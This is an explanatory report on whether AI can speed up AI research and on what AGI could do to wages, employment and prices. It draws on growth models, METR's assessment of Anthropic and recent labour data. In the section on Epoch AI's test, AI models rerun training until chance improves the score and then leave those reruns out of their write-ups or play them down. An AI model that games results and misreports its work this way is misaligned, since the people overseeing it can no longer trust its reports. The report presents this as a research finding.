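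Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020) calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling the density of computer chips had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chips kept improving at about the same rate because the industry kept hiring. In the AI loop, efficiency gains supply the additional researchers. Progress speeds up if $r$ is above one, because researchers are added faster than the work gets harder, and slows if $r$ is below one.

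*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects the published estimates of $r$. Erdil and colleagues based theirs on the history of chess programs, and Davidson and Houlden used computer vision. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives separate estimates for vision and language models. Tadepalli added one based mainly on how fast the computing needed to run a language model has fallen. The last two columns of the table apply the formula above to each central estimate, again assuming the first doubling takes 12 months.

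| Evidence | Source | $r$ (range) | Each doubling, relative to the last | All doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 (0.53–1.12) | 1.15 | No limit |
| Running language models | Tadepalli | 1.07 (0.45–2.52) | 0.96 | 23 years |
| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 (0.4–3.6) | 0.89 | 9 years |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 (0.73–2.09) | 0.87 | 7.5 years |
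| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 (1.07–3.21) | 0.72 | 3.6 years |

Most of the central estimates are above one, but only one of the ranges excludes values below one, and only narrowly. The table also shows that values above one can lead to very different futures. At 1.07 the explosion takes 23 years, long enough that the supply of chips would probably matter more than the loop.

The data behind these numbers are poor, and Ho and Whitfill themselves warn that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise. They measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in a field, so their result depends on where they drew the field's boundary. The estimates also come from years when companies were buying far more chips, and some of the progress credited to research may have been possible only because of the extra computing, which would make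 the true $r$ lower. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including them would make $r$ higher. Most also measure the efficiency of training, while the size of the machine workforce depends on the efficiency of running a trained model.

Chan and colleagues averaged Ho and Whitfill's estimates, which gives an $r$ of about 1.39, and calculated that full automation would make progress ten times faster within about 17 months. They assumed that the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 76 percent as long as the last. This is quicker than the formula above gives for the same $r$, because the averaged estimates imply that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. Growth theory normally assumes that it less than doubles the rate, since researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's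 work. If doubling the researchers exactly doubles the rate, each doubling takes 82 percent as long as the last and the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months. The conclusion is similar, but both calculations make the optimistic assumption that $r$ stays constant and nothing else slows progress.

### Whether more researchers can replace better ones

In the simple model, many weak researchers are equal to a few strong ones. Tadepalli objects that, on this assumption, enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. A better model has to separate the share of research tasks that AI can do from how much work it does per chip on those tasks.

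Machines have to quickly become more efficient at the tasks they can do and also learn to do more tasks. If they become very efficient at some tasks but people still have to do the others, the human tasks hold up everything else. If they learn to do more tasks without becoming more efficient, an AI company has to spread the same chips over more work. Tadepalli estimates a separate return for each kind of improvement, and the loop of AI improving AI explodes only if both returns are above one.

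To estimate the first, Tadepalli used METR's time horizons and assumed that a longer horizon lets AI take over a predictable share of the remaining research. The central estimate is 3.45, well above one. The central estimate for efficiency is the 1.07 in the table. Of 200,000 simulations that allowed for uncertainty in every input, 49 percent ended in an explosion. Tadepalli cautions that this is not a probability, and the figure is less informative than its sensitivity to the rate of efficiency progress. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest progress ended in an explosion, compared with 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. Existing estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten.

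### Chips for experiments

Neither model includes the chips that researchers use to test their ideas. Most new training methods don't work, and researchers usually find out by training an AI model with them. If a company's machine researchers produced a thousand times as many ideas but the company had no additional chips, most of the ideas would have to wait to be tested.

How much a shortage of computing power would slow AI research done by AI depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. In one version of their analysis, labour and computing were substitutes, so a company with more researchers could make do with fewer experiments. When they accounted for the growing size of the leading models, labour and computing were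 complements, so extra researchers would add little without extra chips.

The two answers differ because nobody knows whether useful experiments must grow along with the largest models. Chan and colleagues conclude that if experiments must grow, the limited data rule out an explosion driven by software alone. More efficient software would not help, because it reduces the computing power needed for experiments and for the largest training runs by the same proportion. But researchers can already predict the results of some large training runs from very small ones, and machine researchers might find ways to do this more often.

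### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Until late 2026, outsiders had to rely mostly on what companies chose to publish about their own speed-up. METR then spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

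METR published the results on 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the underlying numbers. Scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

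METR attributed perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI but stressed that this estimate was uncertain. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but thought that factors other than AI had probably mattered more in late 2025.

Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR said this lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier models scored below their true ability, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

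Readers also have to take much of the case on trust. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR states that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did this because the material could help competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The assessment is still much better evidence than a company's own announcement, because METR saw the material and was free to state its main conclusions.

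However, a doubling of speed doesn't show that $r$ is above one. While a company is handing its research over to machines, progress speeds up whatever $r$ is, because the machines add to the human workforce. AI may also be collecting the easiest gains first. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* compares research to picking fruit from a tree, where AI can reach only to a certain height. It cites an experiment in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let agents improve a training program. The changes that worked included small adjustments to settings and even a change to the random numbers the program started from. If AI is mainly finding the easy improvements, a burst of progress will be followed by a slowdown unless AI becomes able to find harder ones.

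METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That would be the most important finding for judging the loop, but it is also among the hardest to check. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

### How much machine labour a doubling takes

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI really has come close to doubling the overall rate of progress, it must have increased the amount of research labour by much more. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.) Models improve through both better software and more computing for training, so doubling overall progress through software alone would require software to improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before.

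Better software requires both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the number of chips for experiments stays fixed, progress grows with the square root of labour, so making progress two to three times faster takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner, and Cotra estimates that after several months the necessary increase in labour is about tenfold. Anthropic's employees report a similar figure, about twelvefold. But in May 2026 METR had criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic staff for its small sample and the framing of its questions, and pointed to its own research on how badly people estimate such effects.

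Cotra presents the tenfold figure as a sign of how powerful the models have become. It also shows how much the shortage of chips already limits progress, since on her assumptions a company that multiplies its research labour by ten only about doubles its progress. For the loop to keep accelerating, machine labour has to grow fast enough to make up for that shortfall every time.

### The forecasts that followed

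Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its scenario *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. They now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed the work. By their definition, this is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only its AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

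They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that, before 2028, AI would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and able to automate all white-collar work. This definition comes close to the threshold at which people can no longer compete, though it leaves out cost.

The group made several forecasts by extending different data. The recent trend in "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments, gave July or September 2027. Employees' reports of their own speed-up gave mid-2028, and Anthropic's figures for automated work gave late 2027. The dates are close, but much of the evidence behind them comes from the same company in the same year, so an error in Anthropic's data could move several of them together.

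The group's own model gave the earliest date, with a median of February 2027. In August, even its most aggressive version had put the chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November at less than 4 percent. For the new forecast, the group kept the model but discarded the simulations that didn't match METR's estimate. If a model gives such a low probability to something that then appears to happen, either the measurement or the model is wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for an error in their model but reached no firm conclusion, so February 2027 is the least convincing of their dates. When they also assumed a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the model gave a later date.

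Other researchers have been far more doubtful about an explosion. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites the 2023 AI Impacts survey, in which researchers' median estimate was a 20 percent chance of explosive growth two years after machines outperform people at every task.

### A whole research project

Speeding up researchers is easier than replacing them. In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether AI could replace them, and *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the results. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours on graphics chips, without internet access, to invent a new method for improving a model after its initial training. Owen and Bye compared the results with a recent human method, in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. Neither AI had seen the paper that introduced that method.

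GPT-5.6 Sol achieved at most 35 percent of the human method's gain, and only 15 percent after Owen and Bye adjusted for how much its method slowed training. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but barely mentioned them in its write-up, and Sol left them out altogether.

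The paper was probably in the training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, but neither matched its results. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the published method and abandoned it after several disappointing experiments. The models evidently had trouble carrying out good ideas as well as coming up with them.

This is a single, hard task. Published methods are the successes among many human attempts, and most researchers given the same budget would probably fail too. The misleading write-ups may matter more for the loop than the low scores. If people have to check every result, they remain a bottleneck no matter how many machine researchers a company can run.

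Epoch's results are compatible with METR's. People at Anthropic can supply the ideas and catch the errors while models do most of the rest of the work, and such a team can move much faster than before even if no model can finish a project by itself. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* finds that the gap between checkable and open-ended tasks also exists within AI research.

### Where the loop would level off

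No real process reaches infinity in 41 months. Growth that looks exponential usually turns out to be the early part of an S-curve, which flattens as it approaches a limit. Ord (2026) accepts this in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* but points out that the limit may be many orders of magnitude above the starting point. A model that predicts infinity could then still describe a huge rise correctly, even though it is badly wrong about where the rise ends.

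Ord thinks the time each trip around the loop takes may limit growth, which can become vertical only if that time shrinks towards zero. Chan and colleagues put the longest training runs at three months or more. In the example with $r = 2$, efficiency has doubled five times after about 34 months, and the sixth doubling should take only two months. If each new generation of AI still needs a three-month training run, progress can't follow the formula much beyond that point. Progress might still remain extremely fast, because a generation could bring several doublings and companies can improve a model without training a new one from scratch.

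Machines can overtake people even if the curve never goes vertical, as long as they improve enough before it flattens. Even at $r = 0.7$, the loop makes software 32 times as efficient in about ten years, and in reality companies would be adding chips the whole time. But the gains may not spread evenly. AI agents can quickly test whether a change to a training program works. In biology, as Chan and colleagues note, progress may depend on slower and more expensive feedback from the real world, so machines could overtake people at AI research well before they overtake them at designing drugs.

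## What happens to wages when machines do everything better

People can still have work when machines do every job better. As long as there are too few machines to do everything, their owners gain by using them for the most valuable jobs and paying people to do some of the others. Economists explain this with comparative advantage. Whoever gives up the least other output by doing a job has a comparative advantage in it, so even someone who is worse at everything has a comparative advantage in something.

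Comparative advantage guarantees people something useful to do, but not a decent wage. The forum post *Why I'm worried about job loss* notes that people could keep a comparative advantage in a few remaining tasks at a fraction of today's pay.

### A letter writer and a machine

Suppose a machine can use an hour of computing power to produce either 100 units of research, worth $1 each, or 50 letters. A person can produce either one unit of research or 5 letters in an hour. The machine is a hundred times better than the person at research and ten times better at letters. But each letter the machine writes costs $2 in lost research, while each letter the person writes costs only 20 cents.

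If the person writes five letters, that frees six minutes of compute, which produce another 10 units of research. The machine's owner therefore gains by hiring the person at any wage below $10 an hour. In general, the most an employer would pay is

$$w_{\max} = \frac{h}{m}\,p$$

where $h$ is what the person produces in an hour, $m$ is what the machine produces in an hour of compute, and $p$ is what that hour of compute would earn in its best other use. Here that is 5/50 of $100. The actual wage may be lower, because people will compete for the work if there are more of them than there are letters to write.

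Now suppose companies build chips and power stations until an hour of compute costs $1. They use the extra compute for less and less valuable research, until the last hour produces only $1 worth. A machine-written letter then costs 2 cents, so an employer would pay the person at most 10 cents an hour. The person writes as well as before and still has the comparative advantage in letters, but the wage has collapsed because compute is cheap.

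Ten cents would buy more than it does today, because machines would have made many other things cheaper. Whether anyone could live on it depends on the prices of food, housing and energy, which require land and fuel as well as thinking.

The example also clarifies what the threshold means by machines being cheaper at every cognitive task. A person can always undercut a machine at something by accepting a low enough wage, so the condition can only mean that people would have to work for less than they could accept, or live on, to compete.

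### Whether compute stays scarce

The best-known optimistic argument comes from the economics writer Noah Smith. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), he imagines an AI that produces $1,000 of value in a one-hour medical appointment, while a human doctor produces $200. If the same compute could produce $2,000 of value in electrical engineering, it makes sense to use it there and leave the appointment to the doctor, even though the AI is five times better at it. In a society that AI had made very rich, patients might happily pay a human doctor $2,000.

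Many technologists reply that compute will become too cheap for this to matter. Smith answers that more AI makes society richer, which raises demand for AI, so there will always be more valuable uses for compute. But wages depend on what the last hour of compute earns, which can fall even as the total value of compute rises. If companies can supply another hour for $1, they will keep adding capacity as long as that hour earns more, so wages will stay high only if something limits how much capacity they can add.

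Smith suggests that the cost of chip factories, which doubles about every four years, might keep compute scarce. However, newer factories also make much better chips, and Epoch AI found that AI performance is getting cheaper at a record pace. When Smith reposted the essay in 2026, he stressed that he had only said high wages were possible. He added that the essay could be read as a case for limiting the land and energy that data centres use. A legal limit could keep compute scarce, but then the limit, not comparative advantage alone, would be protecting wages.

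### The comparison with horses

Horses also had a comparative advantage, in pulling things, but it didn't save them when motor vehicles arrived. Smith explains that although feed had become cheaper, horses also took up urban land and people's time, which had become more valuable in other uses. People and AI similarly compete for energy. If AI's owners can turn more energy into more compute, they might bid up the price of energy until other people can't afford fuel or food. Smith gives a milder precedent from the Colorado River, where agribusiness takes most of the water and sometimes leaves local households short.

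The researcher Matthew Barnett develops this argument in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025). He starts with a standard formula for an economy's output,

$$Y = A\,L^{a}K^{b}W^{c}, \qquad a+b+c=1$$

where $L$ is labour, $K$ is capital such as factories and railways, $W$ is land and $A$ is the level of technology. An AGI that can replace any worker, including manual workers, amounts to a huge increase in $L$. To see the effect on wages, take $a=0.6$, $b=0.3$ and $c=0.1$. If machines multiply the supply of labour by ten and nothing else changes, the wage falls by 60 percent. If capital also grows tenfold, the fall is only about 21 percent. But land is fixed, so if labour and capital both grow a thousandfold, the wage halves unless better technology makes up the difference.

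Technology would only have to double to do that, and Barnett thinks faster innovation could keep wages rising for many years after AGI arrives. He doubts it could do so forever. Growth of just 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about $10^{129}$, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slows, machine workers will keep multiplying as long as each one earns more than it costs to run. If running a machine worker costs less than feeding a person, wages can fall below subsistence, the minimum a person needs to stay alive.

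Barnett guesses that there is a one-in-three chance that wages will crash within 20 years and a two-in-three chance that they will within 100. His argument for the direction of wages is much stronger than his argument for the dates. For wages to crash within 20 years, machine workers would have to multiply much faster than the factories, roads and railways they use, but those workers could help build more factories, roads and railways.

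Unlike horses, people can also own land and vote to limit the machines that compete with them. Smith expects governments to tax AI's owners or restrict its energy use rather than let people starve. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, expect living standards to rise sharply even as wages collapse, because people also have income from other sources, such as investments. They run Mechanize, which aims to automate all work, so they have an interest in that conclusion. Both predictions depend on who owns the machines and who holds political power after wages have fallen.

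### A wage tied to the compute that would replace it

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo reaches a less bleak conclusion. He assumes that machines can do any work, including physical work, given enough compute, and that the supply of compute keeps growing. In his model, continued growth requires more bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, but not more supplementary work, such as crafts and hospitality.

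In Restrepo's model, machines eventually take on all bottleneck work, including the part in which people have a comparative advantage. The number of people is fixed while compute keeps growing, so any essential task left only to people would hold back the rest of the economy. People can still do this work alongside machines. This is consistent with trade theory, in which a country much larger than its trading partner can produce both goods and set their prices, and the small country has to sell at those prices.

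An hour of someone's work is then worth whatever could be made with the compute it saves. The same rule applied in the letter example, but there all the extra compute went into less and less valuable research. In the model, the value of compute falls for a while and then levels off above zero, because machines expand every essential kind of work together and more compute always produces proportionally more output. Wages therefore level off too, while the economy keeps growing.

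The labour share, meaning the part of national income that pays for work, therefore tends towards zero. It can be no larger than

$$\frac{H}{Q+H}$$

where $Q$ is all the compute in the economy and $H$ is the compute it would take to replace everyone's work. Once there is a hundred times as much compute as that, labour's share is below 1 percent. Restrepo cites an estimate that the world's compute could eventually reach $10^{54}$ operations a second, compared with $10^{16}$ to $10^{18}$ for a human brain. Even with eight billion brains at the higher figure, the share would be about one part in $10^{26}$. This is where his title comes from. The economy would collapse today if half of all people stopped working, but in that future almost nothing would change.

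Restrepo also proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. If they were lower, a group of workers could set up a zone without AI, produce things in the old way and earn more. The proof assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If the zone also needs land or energy, it has to outbid the AI economy for them, and he accepts that the argument then fails. The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds because the model's pre-AGI workers use no compute or other machinery, whereas today's workers earn much more than they could without machines.

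### How wages can fall before machines do everything

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, include the machinery that people already use. They divide all work into very small tasks and suppose that machines can do a share $\Phi$ of them, while only people can do the rest. The tasks depend on one another, so a shortage of any one limits the value of the others. With the values used in the paper's simulations, output is

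$$Y = \frac{A}{\Phi^2/K + (1-\Phi)^2/L}$$

People earn high wages as long as they are scarce compared with capital, which requires $\Phi$ to be below $K/(K+L)$. Beyond that point there are more than enough people for the remaining human tasks, so some have to compete with machines on the automated ones, and everyone's wage falls to what a unit of capital earns. The simulations start with 4.6 units of capital for each unit of labour, so the tipping point comes when 82 percent of tasks are automated. The table shows what the formula gives if automation advances while capital stays the same.

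| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 61% (the starting point) | 2.14 | 1.40 |
| 70% | 2.54 | 1.17 |
| 80% | 2.79 | 0.62 |
| 82% or more | 2.80 | 0.50 |

Output rises by almost a third while the wage falls by almost two-thirds, and most of the fall comes before the tipping point. The final wage, 0.50, is exactly what people would earn in this model without machines. So wages can fall steeply from today's level without violating Restrepo's guarantee.

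In reality people would also save and invest, and more capital makes labour scarce again. Wages therefore depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. In the first, machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, and wages rise indefinitely. In the second, machines take over every task within 20 years, and wages rise a little but collapse before the 20 years are up. In the third, full automation takes five years, and wages collapse after about three. In the fourth, a burst of automation is followed by slow progress on a long tail of harder tasks. Wages collapse early and start to recover around the ninth year, once investment has caught up.

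If land or minerals account for a tenth of output in the model, wages peak after about ten years even in the mildest scenario, and labour stops being scarce after 25 years. If machines also speed up research, better technology can raise wages even after they have collapsed.

Korinek and Suh also calculate what would happen if a government slowed automation to maximise wages. In the 20-year scenario, the government would step in around year 14, and wages would then keep growing instead of collapsing. The economy would lose little output at first, but eventually it would give up almost all the output it could have had. By then, taxing the machines' output and paying people directly would leave them far better off than slowing automation.

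### Physical work

The scenario with a long tail resembles a world where machines do all the thinking but still struggle with plumbing or nursing. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), a reply to Restrepo, uses the observation that movement and perception, which people find easy, are hard for machines. If some essential physical work stays impossible to automate, and physical work always receives a fraction $\beta$ of national income, labour keeps that share forever. The wage for physical work is then

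$$w = \beta\left(\frac{X_c}{X_p}\right)^{1-\beta}$$

where $X_c$ is the amount of cognitive work that machines do and $X_p$ is the amount of physical work that people do. Former office workers looking for manual jobs would increase $X_p$. Suppose $\beta$ is one half and the number of manual workers doubles. If machines increase cognitive output tenfold, manual wages more than double. If they increase it by only half, manual wages fall by 13 percent. Manual workers gain only if cognitive output grows faster than their own numbers.

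This refuge could be very large for a while, because Anthropic estimates that robots are still too expensive for almost all job tasks and that their prices are falling slowly. But if robots can do the work at some price, that price limits what a person can earn, as in the letter example, and AI engineers might bring robot prices down much faster than before. Also, a 58-year-old accountant may not be able to become a roofer, however well roofing pays.

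### Work that people want a person to do

Some customers want a human even when a machine would do the job better. Korinek and Suh call such work "nostalgic jobs" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. If there are enough of these jobs, labour stays scarce and wages keep growing even after machines can do everything. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, begins with the "relational sector" as something that might stay scarce.

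Restrepo doubts that the preference for human workers would survive a large enough difference in quality. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if a system as good as the best therapists in the world were available at any hour, or deny a sick child a far better diagnosis because it lacked the human touch. This is persuasive where customers mainly want a result, but less so where the person is part of what they are paying for, as with Magnus Carlsen's chess games. Millions of people can watch the same few players, so work of that kind supports few incomes. Care, teaching and hospitality could employ far more people, because each worker can serve only one customer or a small group at a time.

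How much human work would pay depends on the share of income that people spend on it. Suppose income per person is 100 today, of which 55 is pay for work, and AI raises income to 1,000 after adjusting for price changes. Average pay would be 100, nearly twice today's, if people spent 10 percent of their income on work done by humans, but only 20 if they spent 2 percent. Nobody knows which share is more realistic, and it depends partly on whether income is spread widely or goes to a few owners, who can each use only so many waiters and tutors.

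The preference may also weaken. Korinek and Suh cite earlier work suggesting that using human judges could become hard to defend once AI judges were clearly fairer and more consistent. Robots might also become hard to tell from people, for example if a robot priest made deliberate mistakes to pass as human.

### Jobs and pay in 2026

None of these models describes the economy of 2026, in which machines had not crossed the threshold, but there are early signs of how AI is affecting work. The most detailed come from American payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees at a fixed set of firms until June 2026. They found no widespread job losses. Employment in the 20 percent of occupations most exposed to AI had grown by about 4 percent since November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, compared with 6 percent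 overall.

Workers aged 22 to 25 were an exception. Their employment fell by about 11 percent in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the less exposed ones. Employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones, compared with 15 percent lower a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Firms were mostly hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and base pay had not adjusted in the same way. A wage model would therefore miss most of the effect so far, which is that fewer young people are being hired.

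Brynjolfsson and colleagues stress that they have not shown that AI caused this. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, it shrinks when they account for education, and it is smaller in national surveys than in their data. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, which makes higher borrowing costs a less likely explanation. The strongest evidence that AI is at least part of the cause is that the declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where they use it for assistance. According to a policy brief from SIEPR, an economic research institute at Stanford, other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain.

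French data show part of the same pattern. The Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, but total headcount had not discernibly fallen. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) concludes that it is too early to measure the total effect, partly because firms still make only modest use of AI. Genre and Parpais surveyed some 7,000 French firms in early 2026 and found that two-thirds of those with at least 20 employees used generative AI, mainly in support functions. Firms expected it to reduce employment moderately over the next three years.

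The Canadian evidence fits an AI explanation less well. Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI caused the fall in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026) reports that youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. A weak job market alone can reduce youth hiring, since firms that are cutting back often stop recruiting before they dismiss anyone. The American comparison between exposed and unexposed jobs partly accounts for this, but a downturn that hit office work hardest could still look like an effect of AI.

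American workers' share of income has also fallen. The International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (December 2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026, employees' pay and benefits were 49.6 percent of gross domestic income, which is all income earned in the country. That puts 2026 on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. The figure excludes what self-employed people earn, so the recent jump in one-person firms may explain a little of the fall.

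Wages can rise even as labour's share of income falls. If income per person doubles while labour's share drops from 60 to 50 percent, pay still rises by two-thirds. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that the declining share contributed 16 percent of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019, because automation made workers more productive. In the model of *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), the result depends on how easily AI can replace workers, measured by the elasticity of substitution. More AI lowers labour's share when this elasticity is above 1, but lowers the wage itself only when it is above about 3.

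Wages can therefore still be growing even with the share at 49.6 percent, and the share was falling long before ChatGPT. A lasting fall in real pay in the occupations most exposed to AI would be much better evidence that competition from machines had begun to determine wages.

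## The case for abundance, and what could stay scarce

A lower wage can still buy a better life if prices fall faster than pay. People who expect AI to bring abundance think this will happen. They expect AI to make cognitive work almost free, which would speed up science and engineering, and robots to extend the gains to physical work. Competition would then drive prices down until most people could afford things only the rich can buy now, such as a full-time tutor or the best medical care.

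### What the advocates promise

In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman expects intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. He thinks shortages of both have long limited progress, and that with plenty of each, and good governance, people could in theory have anything else. Once machines build the data centres, he expects the cost of intelligence to fall to near the cost of electricity. He says an average ChatGPT query in 2025 used 0.34 watt-hours. At that rate, one kilowatt-hour, which costs perhaps 10 to 20 cents, covers about 2,900 queries.

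Altman concludes that intelligence "too cheap to meter" is within reach. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, used the same phrase about electricity in 1954. Nuclear fuel turned out to be cheap, but power stations were expensive, and the cost of chips and data centres could likewise keep the price of AI up.

Musk promises a "universal high income". In an April 2026 post quoted in Reason's *Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'* (2026), he proposed that the US government send people cheques to make up for unemployment caused by AI. He said this wouldn't cause inflation, because AI and robots would make output grow far more than the money supply. He has also said that work could be optional in 10 to 20 years and that people won't need to save, according to Fox Business' *Musk predicts AI will create 'universal high income'*. Fortune (2025) quotes his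 guess that money will eventually "stop being relevant", but notes that he gave no details of how a universal high income would work when he presented it in 2024.

Musk's point about inflation is sound for the average price. If output doubles while spending rises by half, that price falls by a quarter. But robots can't build more coastline, so the cheques might push up the price of a house by the sea even as robot-built cars got cheaper.

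Communications of the ACM's *Three AI Futures* describes a similar promise in S. M. Sohn's book *The Last AI of Humanity*, in which companies and governments automated without AGI supply food, energy and essential services at almost no cost. The article objects that automation often moves work instead of removing it. When an organisation replaces its service staff with online forms, its productivity rises, but its users spend more time doing the work themselves.

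### A century of biology in ten years

Many advocates, including Clark in his IMF lecture, expect much of the benefit to come through science. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives the most detailed argument for this in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagines millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He predicts they would make 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. That progress could include preventing or treating nearly all natural infectious disease, reducing cancer cases and deaths by 95 percent or more, and doubling the human lifespan to about 150 years.

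Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of all progress in biology. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many discoveries also came later than they could have. Biologists knew about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, in the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. If a shortage of talent is what limits discovery, millions of talented machines could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. Amodei doubts they could make them a hundred times as often, because cells and animals take time to grow and some experiments depend on the results of others.

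The CRISPR example relies heavily on hindsight. Biologists in 1990 could have pursued thousands of other odd features of bacteria. If a machine had suggested all of them, finding the one that mattered would have taken a great many laboratories. Unless laboratories also got faster, the delay would move from having ideas to testing them.

Drugs must also go through clinical trials. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any benefit. The mRNA vaccines for COVID worked very well, and regulators approved them in nine months. Better drugs could therefore shorten trials, but not for every condition. No trial can show within ten years that a treatment lets people live to 150, as Amodei accepts in a footnote. He hopes for a biological marker that reliably tracks ageing, though researchers would first have to show that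 changing the marker lengthens life.

He is less confident about the economies of poor countries. His "dream scenario" is growth of 20 percent a year, which he says would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per person in 5 to 10 years. Starting from his figure of about $2,000 per person, that rate gives about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. China's income per person is roughly $13,000, so catching up would take the full ten years, and longer if the population keeps growing.

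### From thinking to physical goods

Amodei's machines have no bodies, so most houses, meals and hospital beds would still depend on people or robots. The economist Charles Jones called designing better robots a critical step in an interview with Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2026). AI agents could, for example, run simulations to work out how to build a mechanical hand that grips as well as a human one.

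Altman expects people to build the first million humanoid robots in the usual way. Those robots could then mine materials, drive trucks and run factories to make more robots. If their number doubled every year, the million would grow to about a billion in ten years. If building new mines and power stations stretched the doubling time to five years, it would reach only four million in that time.

Robots still cost too much for nearly all job tasks. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) predicts that growth will probably accelerate once human thinking is no longer essential to production, but that physical capital, such as machinery and buildings, will become the new bottleneck.

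### How much free thinking adds to output

Suppose a construction company spends half its budget on design and half on building, and every house needs a fixed amount of each. AI then makes design free. If the architects can become builders, the company can build twice as many houses. If they can't, it builds no more houses than before, because it has the same number of builders.

In general, when production needs its inputs in fixed proportions and a share $s$ of the cost becomes free, output can rise by a factor of at most

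$$\frac{1}{1-s}$$

Output doubles at $s=0.5$ and grows tenfold at $s=0.9$, assuming everyone whose old task is now free can move to the remaining tasks.

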